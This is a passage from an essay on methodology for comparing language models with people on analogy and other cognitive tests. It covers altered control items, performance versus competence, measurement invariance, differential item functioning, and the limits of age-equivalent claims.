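The language model and the people both score 76 per cent. More items of the same kind would not help support a claim about reasoning, since they would only show more precisely that the scores are equal.

A hypothetical second version of the test keeps C and the five options but changes the A:B pair. For example, horse:foal replaces horse:stable, so the right match for "chicken" becomes the chick instead of the coop. Across the test, each of the four options that used to be wrong is the new answer equally often.

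- X applies the new relations. If they are no harder than the old ones, it scores 76 per cent again.
- Y gives the same answers as before. The 76 that were right are now wrong. On the other 24 items, its choice has a one in four chance of being the new answer, so it gets about six right.

| | Original items (%) | Altered items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| X, which maps and sometimes guesses | 76 | 76 |
| Y, which follows association | 76 | 6 |

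Ten altered items would be enough to tell X and Y apart. If we classify a solver as a mapper when it gets at least four right, we would misclassify either one less than once in 300 tries.

Real models may well do some of both, mapping correctly on a share m of the items and following association on the rest. Such a model would score m + 0.76 × (1 − m) on the original items and m + 0.06 × (1 − m) on the altered ones, a drop of 0.70 × (1 − m). If its score fell from 86 to 44 per cent, the drop would be 42 points and m would be 40 per cent. People would have to take both versions too, because part of the drop could come from harder relations in the altered items.

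Passing the altered items rules out Y but not every shortcut, because each control excludes only the alternatives that somebody has thought of. A solver that picked the option most like B would also choose "chick" when B is "foal". To detect this shortcut, we'd need an option such as "lamb", which is more like a foal than a chick is but has nothing to do with chickens.

Researchers who study infants have the same problem. In her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell recounts a 2007 experiment in which babies reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they put the bounce in the pushing scenes instead, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed. The original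 study's first author objected to details of the new scenes. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no clear preference for the helper.

Mitchell also describes direct evidence that models can reach right answers by unintended rules. Her group gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, simple grid puzzles that each tested one concept, such as horizontal and vertical, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time and the models about 70 per cent. On one puzzle, o3 stated a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid.

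### A low score can hide an ability

Now imagine solver Z, which maps relations correctly on 90 of the 100 items and guesses on the other ten. It would score 92 per cent, except that the test asks for the letter of the chosen option, and on 40 per cent of the items Z gives a random letter. Its score is

0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.63

Z scores 63, while Y, which never maps anything, scores 76. If the researchers asked for the word itself, Z's score would rise to 92 and Y's would stay the same.

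Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers often mistake performance for competence when they compare people with machines. Developmental psychologists learned to avoid this mistake with babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but may simply have poor control of their hands. In experiments that only require them to look, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

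Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fair, with examples from image recognition.

Equal scores better support a claim about reasoning when the machine has limits like those of people. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina first, fooling the network took changes that also made the cat look like a dog to people.

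**A comparison should put people under the same limits as the machine.** Having to pick from a fixed list helps explain why some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

**People and networks should each get a version of the task that suits them.** People recognize a small patch of a picture down to a certain size and then suddenly fail. Networks showed the same sudden drop on patches chosen for them, but seemed to decline gradually on patches chosen for people.

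All three have counterparts in analogy research. Giving a model a time limit would impose a human limit on it, and making people answer letter puzzles immediately would impose the limit that some models faced. Spelling out the Greek letters adapted the task for models.

Defenders of a model could excuse every failure as a problem with the test. To guard against this, Firestone suggests removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which was much stronger evidence against a capacity for language than a failure to speak. Firestone accepts a similar case against the image networks of the time, which remained near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, with no obvious limit on their performance to explain it.

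The opposite mistake is to score machines against an inflated picture of human ability, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". An example is expecting that rewording a story should never affect a robust reasoner, although it affected people too.

### Equal conditions or suitable ones

Ivanova and Firestone give advice that can conflict. Ivanova recommends testing models under the same conditions as people by default, and justifying any difference. If people need no training during the test, a model with human-level performance shouldn't need it either. Firestone thinks different conditions are sometimes better, as when psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money.

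The right test conditions depend on the claim. To claim that a model does as well as students on a test, we need conditions that are as equal as possible. The claim that a model can map relations is about what it can do under some reasonable conditions, so a researcher may add examples or change the format to test it. A report that a model matches people is misleading if the model was tested under the most favorable conditions and the people under ordinary ones.

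Readers can judge whether equal scores support a claim about reasoning only if researchers report the test conditions for both people and models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, calls for reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. These details would be just as useful for analogy tests. Current practice in other fields falls far short of this standard. *HumanVQA* reviewed tests that use images and found that 47 of the 49 reports with a human baseline gave a score, but only one gave the resolution of the screen people used.

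### Does the test measure the same thing in both groups?

A test may measure different things in people and in models, even under equal conditions. On the SAT analogy items, for example, students may struggle with the words while models struggle with the relations. Comparing total scores as measures of reasoning requires measurement invariance, which means that the test works the same way in both groups.

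Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition, which dates from 1993. If X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability and g for the group, then

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of the answers. In words, once we know how able a solver is, learning whether it is a model or a child tells us nothing more about which items it will get right.

A test can be invariant across two groups even when their totals differ. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on detecting biased exam items, gives an example in which two groups have clearly different totals although no item is biased. One group may be better at what the test measures. Totals can also be equal without invariance, because items that favor one group can cancel out items that favor the other.

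A simple check is whether the items have roughly the same order of difficulty for both groups. The order can differ greatly even when average scores are similar. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) gave a 22-item chemistry test to 931 high school students and six chatbots, running each chatbot 20 times. The students averaged 71 per cent and the chatbots 76. But the two groups' published scores on the individual items have a correlation of about −0.07, so an item's difficulty for the students was practically unrelated to its difficulty for the chatbots.

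| Chemistry item | Students (%) | Chatbots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15, comparing volumes of gas | 78 | 37 |
| 16, following a solution through several dilutions and other steps | 43 | 92 |
| 19, identifying which substance loses electrons | 37 | 80 |
| 22 | 66 | 24 |

The other check is for items that are unexpectedly easy or hard for one group, a pattern psychologists call differential item functioning. It has three steps.

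1. For each solver and each item, count how many of the *other* items the solver got right. Call this R, a rough measure of ability that the item itself can't influence.
2. Fit an equation for the chance of getting the item right, with G set to 0 for people and 1 for models:

   log odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁R + b₂G + b₃(R × G)

If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the item works the same way for people and models with equal ability. If b₂ is positive and b₃ is zero, the item favors models at every level of ability. If b₃ isn't zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises. If the analysis is repeated with a random sample of people in place of the models, any item that still stands out is a false alarm.

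Zeinfeld and colleagues found ten such items in the chemistry test, four that favored the chatbots and six that favored the students, though one of the ten failed their check of item quality. In the third step, this method raised few false alarms, while a simpler, more common method raised many. Two chemistry experts thought the chatbots did well where fixed rules apply and avoided some typical student misconceptions. The chatbots had more trouble with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

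Their 120 chatbot answer sheets are not equivalent to answer sheets from 120 students, because 20 runs of one chatbot give much the same answers. The test also included images, which most analogy tests don't. But analogy researchers could use the same method, and the Dutch platform's records would be a good place to start because they include a difficulty rating for every item.

The little evidence from other word-based tests is mixed. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), the order of difficulty for models often matches much of the order for people, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports exceptions in puzzles that involve finding words to fit given letters. People found "loll" 83 per cent of the time, while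 the models missed it 98 per cent of the time. The models also missed "data" and "papa" more than 92 per cent of the time, although they know these words.

Invariance may be too much to require. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, notes that some researchers consider the strict version excessive even for comparing groups of people, and that surveys often fail it across countries. Others reply that ignoring such failures distorts the conclusions. A reasonable middle position is that stronger claims need more invariance, so a good deal is needed to conclude that a model and people reason equally well, but none to report that both got 76 per cent.

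### "The level of a 12-year-old"

An age equivalent is the age at which the average child gets a given score. It is useful for children because their abilities tend to develop in a similar order. A child who solves the hard items will usually solve the easy ones, so a teacher can estimate from one number what the child can and can't do.

For a solver whose strengths come in a different order, the number depends on which items the test happens to contain. GPT-4o and the Dutch eight-year-olds had almost the same average over three alphabets. Here is how they and the adults would have compared on tests that used only the Latin alphabet, only the symbols, or half of each:

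| Test | GPT-4o (%) | Eight-year-olds (%) | Adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin only | 85 | 62 | 88 |
| Half Latin, half symbols | 67 | 65 | 89 |
| Symbols only | 48 | 67 | 89 |

GPT-4o scores close to an adult on the first test, level with an eight-year-old on the second and well below that level on the third. The children's scores hardly change across the three tests. The age group GPT-4o matches therefore depends on which items the test designer chooses.

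Similar average scores can hide different abilities on tests other than analogy too. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with people on 13 tasks from psychology. The models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people, but repeated three digits backward only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people. The averages for the two tasks are close, at 68 per cent for the models and 64 for people, even though the models did much better on one and much worse on the other. The digits stayed visible to the models, so the long lists did not test their memory as they test a person's.

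Describing a solver's reasoning by age also suggests what else the solver can do. If we hear that a child reasons like a 12-year-old, we expect the child to follow a 12-year-old's schoolwork. The five weaker models on the Dutch platform scored about as well as 12-year-olds, but that gives no reason to expect them to follow the schoolwork too. Saying that they scored about the average for 12-year-olds on these items would be accurate and wouldn't imply other abilities.

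### Should researchers stop giving models human tests?

Sühr and colleagues argue that human tests are calibrated on people, and that treating a model's score as a measure of the same trait is an error until someone shows that the test works for models. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot had died, because a robot has no pulse.

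Their worked example uses the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Open-mindedness accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in answers among 470 people, but only about 6 per cent across 100 runs of GPT-4.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a much larger study, supports them. It tested 56 models on personality and attitudes to risk. A tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to choose a particular option, explained 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models but only 9 to 16 per cent of those between people. *GYROval* reports that people who agree with a statement tend to disagree with its opposite, whereas models that agree with one tend to agree with both.

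The objection is weaker for analogy tests than for personality tests, because analogies have right answers. A model that always prefers the first option can seem to have a normal personality, but it will do badly on an analogy test that shuffles its options. GPT-5.4 can solve nearly all the puzzles in a reordered alphabet, and that is true whatever the test measures in people. The problem starts when someone treats the score as a measure of how much of a human trait the model has.

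A lack of invariance doesn't show that a model can't reason. Millière and Rathkopf warn against refusing to recognize a genuine ability because it differs from ours. Donvito and Lieto point out that a plane flies by very different means from a bird. They use the example to argue that such machines explain little about their natural counterparts, but it also shows that two things can share an ability and work differently. Whether a model reasons by analogy is therefore a separate question from whether it does so as people do. Tests of whether models and people find the same problems hard or make the same mistakes bear mainly on the second question.

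Sühr and colleagues accept that tests are useful for ranking models, but they want new ones built around traits on which models actually differ. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had already argued that new tests were needed because developers can study a human test, work out the solution themselves and write it into a program, as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY. It proposed testing how well a system acquires new skills.

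New tests would be welcome, but tests designed for people are still useful. Researchers changed one of these tests, gave both versions to people and GPT models, and found that the models relied on a familiar alphabet. They needed the people's results to know that the new version was still a fair puzzle.

### Broad success as evidence

Another reply to these doubts is that a model that succeeds at enough different tasks probably has the ability they test. Ivanova endorses a version of this argument. A model might pass any single test without reasoning, but one that does well on 20 reasoning tasks with different content and formats is more plausibly reasoning than one that does well on a single task.

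Equal scores on several tests are more persuasive when the tests are unlikely to share a flaw. Suppose each test has a 50 per cent chance of containing a loophole that the model can exploit. If the loopholes are independent, the chance that all of five tests have one is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. But if all five are multiple-choice tests with the same flaw in their wrong answer options, one loophole may work on all of them. The chance is then still close to 50 per cent, so the five tests provide little more evidence than one.

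The argument also assumes that if people's scores on a set of tests correlate because the tests measure one ability, models' scores will correlate too, which may not be true. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into standard psychological groups, such as working memory and cognitive control, and checked whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on the remaining task. The standard groups predicted scores no better than random ones. On the tests given to college students, one version of GPT-3 did well on digit matrices but scored close to chance on verbal analogies.

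So the tests have to include different formats and altered versions, as well as more items. In 2023, GPT-3 succeeded on several kinds of analogy, but its scores fell sharply when researchers reordered the alphabet. GPT-5.4's success in 2026 was more robust but covered only one kind. The case would be much stronger if one model solved word analogies, matrices, letter strings and stories, and kept its scores when researchers changed the A:B pair, moved the blank, replaced the alphabet and swapped the order of the stories. People would need to take the same versions, so that researchers could compare a drop in the model's score with any drop in people's scores.
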